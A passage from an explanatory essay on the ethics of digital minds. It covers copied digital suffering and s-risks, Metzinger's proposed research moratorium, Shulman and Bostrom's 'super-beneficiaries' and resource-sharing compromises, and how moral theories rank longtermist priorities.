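- **People who are sure they know the ideal may be dangerous.** A movement could use a perfect future to excuse almost anything done to reach it.

The second and fourth objections are good reasons not to draw up a plan for the galaxy, but we can still keep power divided and protect people's ability to correct mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that not everything depends on getting AI to do what its makers intend. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that institutions should start working out rights for digital beings and rules for resources in space before superintelligent AI arrives, because there may be no time afterwards.

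### Suffering that anyone can copy

Digital minds could make suffering much easier to produce. If a company trained a mind in a way that hurt, then ran a million copies at 1,000 times human speed, the copies would together experience about 2.7 million years of pain in one day, and nobody nearby would hear them suffer.

Digital minds could suffer without anyone intending to be cruel. Pain might be a useful training signal, or researchers might study war by simulating one with people who can feel pain. Bostrom calls harm of this kind "mind crime". Others might cause suffering deliberately, such as a sadist with access to a server or a ruler who wants to frighten an opponent. Some writers call outcomes with astronomical amounts of suffering "s-risks", and think that preventing them should come before increasing happiness.

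The numbers that make the future look valuable also make this danger look large. If 1 per cent of the 10³⁰ lives that Newberry expects were miserable, there would be about a hundred million billion miserable lives for every person who has ever lived. The good lives would still outweigh the miserable ones if each miserable life cancelled out fewer than 99 good ones. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would prefer that this future never happened.

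In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at, or knowingly risks, creating artificial consciousness. A ban would allow time to learn what causes suffering, but it would be hard to enforce, since nobody can yet tell whether a machine is conscious, and it would prevent good digital lives along with bad ones. A narrower rule against training methods that might hurt digital minds would be easier to accept, though it has the same problem of detection. Digital minds could also turn out to be easier to protect than animals, because engineers might be able to find and remove the cause of their pain.

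### What if they deserve more than we do?

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom consider the opposite problem, in which machines they call "super-beneficiaries" gain far more from resources than people do. A digital mind might need very little power, experience many years of life in a single calendar year, enjoy pleasures more intense than any human's, and never get bored of them. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar creature, the "utility monster", to argue against utilitarianism. If we ought to put resources wherever they create the most happiness, we ought to give the monster everything, even the food we need to survive.

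Shulman and Bostrom distinguish this from a claim to higher moral status, where the same amount of pain or pleasure would matter more in one being than in another. Many people think humans have a higher status than mice. If the reason is our richer mental life, a mind as far above us as we are above mice might have an even higher status.

They compare three ways of dividing resources:

| Who gets the resources | To someone who wants the most total welfare | To most humans |
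|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | Very poor | Best |
| Digital minds get everything | Best | Disastrous |
| Digital minds get 99.99%, humans 0.01% | 99.99% as good as the best | Perhaps more than 90% as good as the best |

Under the third option, even 0.01 per cent of the swarm's power would give each of today's eight billion people about 1.6 trillion watts, almost a tenth of what all humanity used in 2012. The compromise works only if the economy grows enormously, because people would starve on 0.01 per cent of today's economy.

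It also works only if the agreement lasts. If each digital mind and each of its copies had a vote, humans could lose their share at the next election. Permanent property rights for humans might prevent this, although future digital minds could reasonably ask why they should respect an agreement made before they existed.

Another solution is never to create super-beneficiaries. This wrongs nobody on a person-affecting view, but it gives up most of the achievable value on the total view. Shulman and Bostrom think it could be terrible either to enslave beings that matter more than we do or to surrender the world to machines that feel nothing. While nobody can tell which kind of machine we have built, making more of them than we can treat well puts their welfare or ours at risk.

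### How the main views rank these aims

In the table below, expansion means settling space sooner, and caution means delaying steps that are hard to reverse, such as launching self-replicating probes or creating billions of digital minds. The rankings are rough, and people who hold the same view often disagree about them.

| View | Survival | Expansion | Quality | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total:** every happy life adds value | 1st, as Bostrom argues | 4th, because settling later costs little | 2nd, or 1st if MacAskill is right | 3rd, because it protects the other aims |
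| **Person-affecting:** only people who exist, or will exist anyway, can benefit | Joint 1st, for the sake of people alive now | 3rd, higher if it could extend their lives | Joint 1st | 4th, except where haste endangers them |
| **Diminishing value:** extra lives matter less once there are many | 1st | 4th | 2nd | 3rd |
| **Suffering-focused:** preventing misery comes first | 3rd, and some would put it last | 4th, because it could spread misery | 1st, meaning less suffering | 2nd |
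| **Rights-based:** some acts are wrong whatever the total | 2nd | 4th | 3rd | 1st, to avoid creating minds we might wrong |

Someone who is unsure which view is right might give each a probability and average the results. The total view would then nearly always largely determine the average, because it involves the largest numbers. If the future holds 100 trillion lives, a total view with a 10 per cent probability contributes ten trillion lives to the average, while a person-affecting view with the other 90 per cent contributes about seven billion.

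Tarsney notes that philosophers dispute whether people should handle moral doubt this way. Another approach is to divide the budget in proportion to how plausible each view seems, so that 10 per cent of the money would be spent according to the total view, however many galaxies might be settled.
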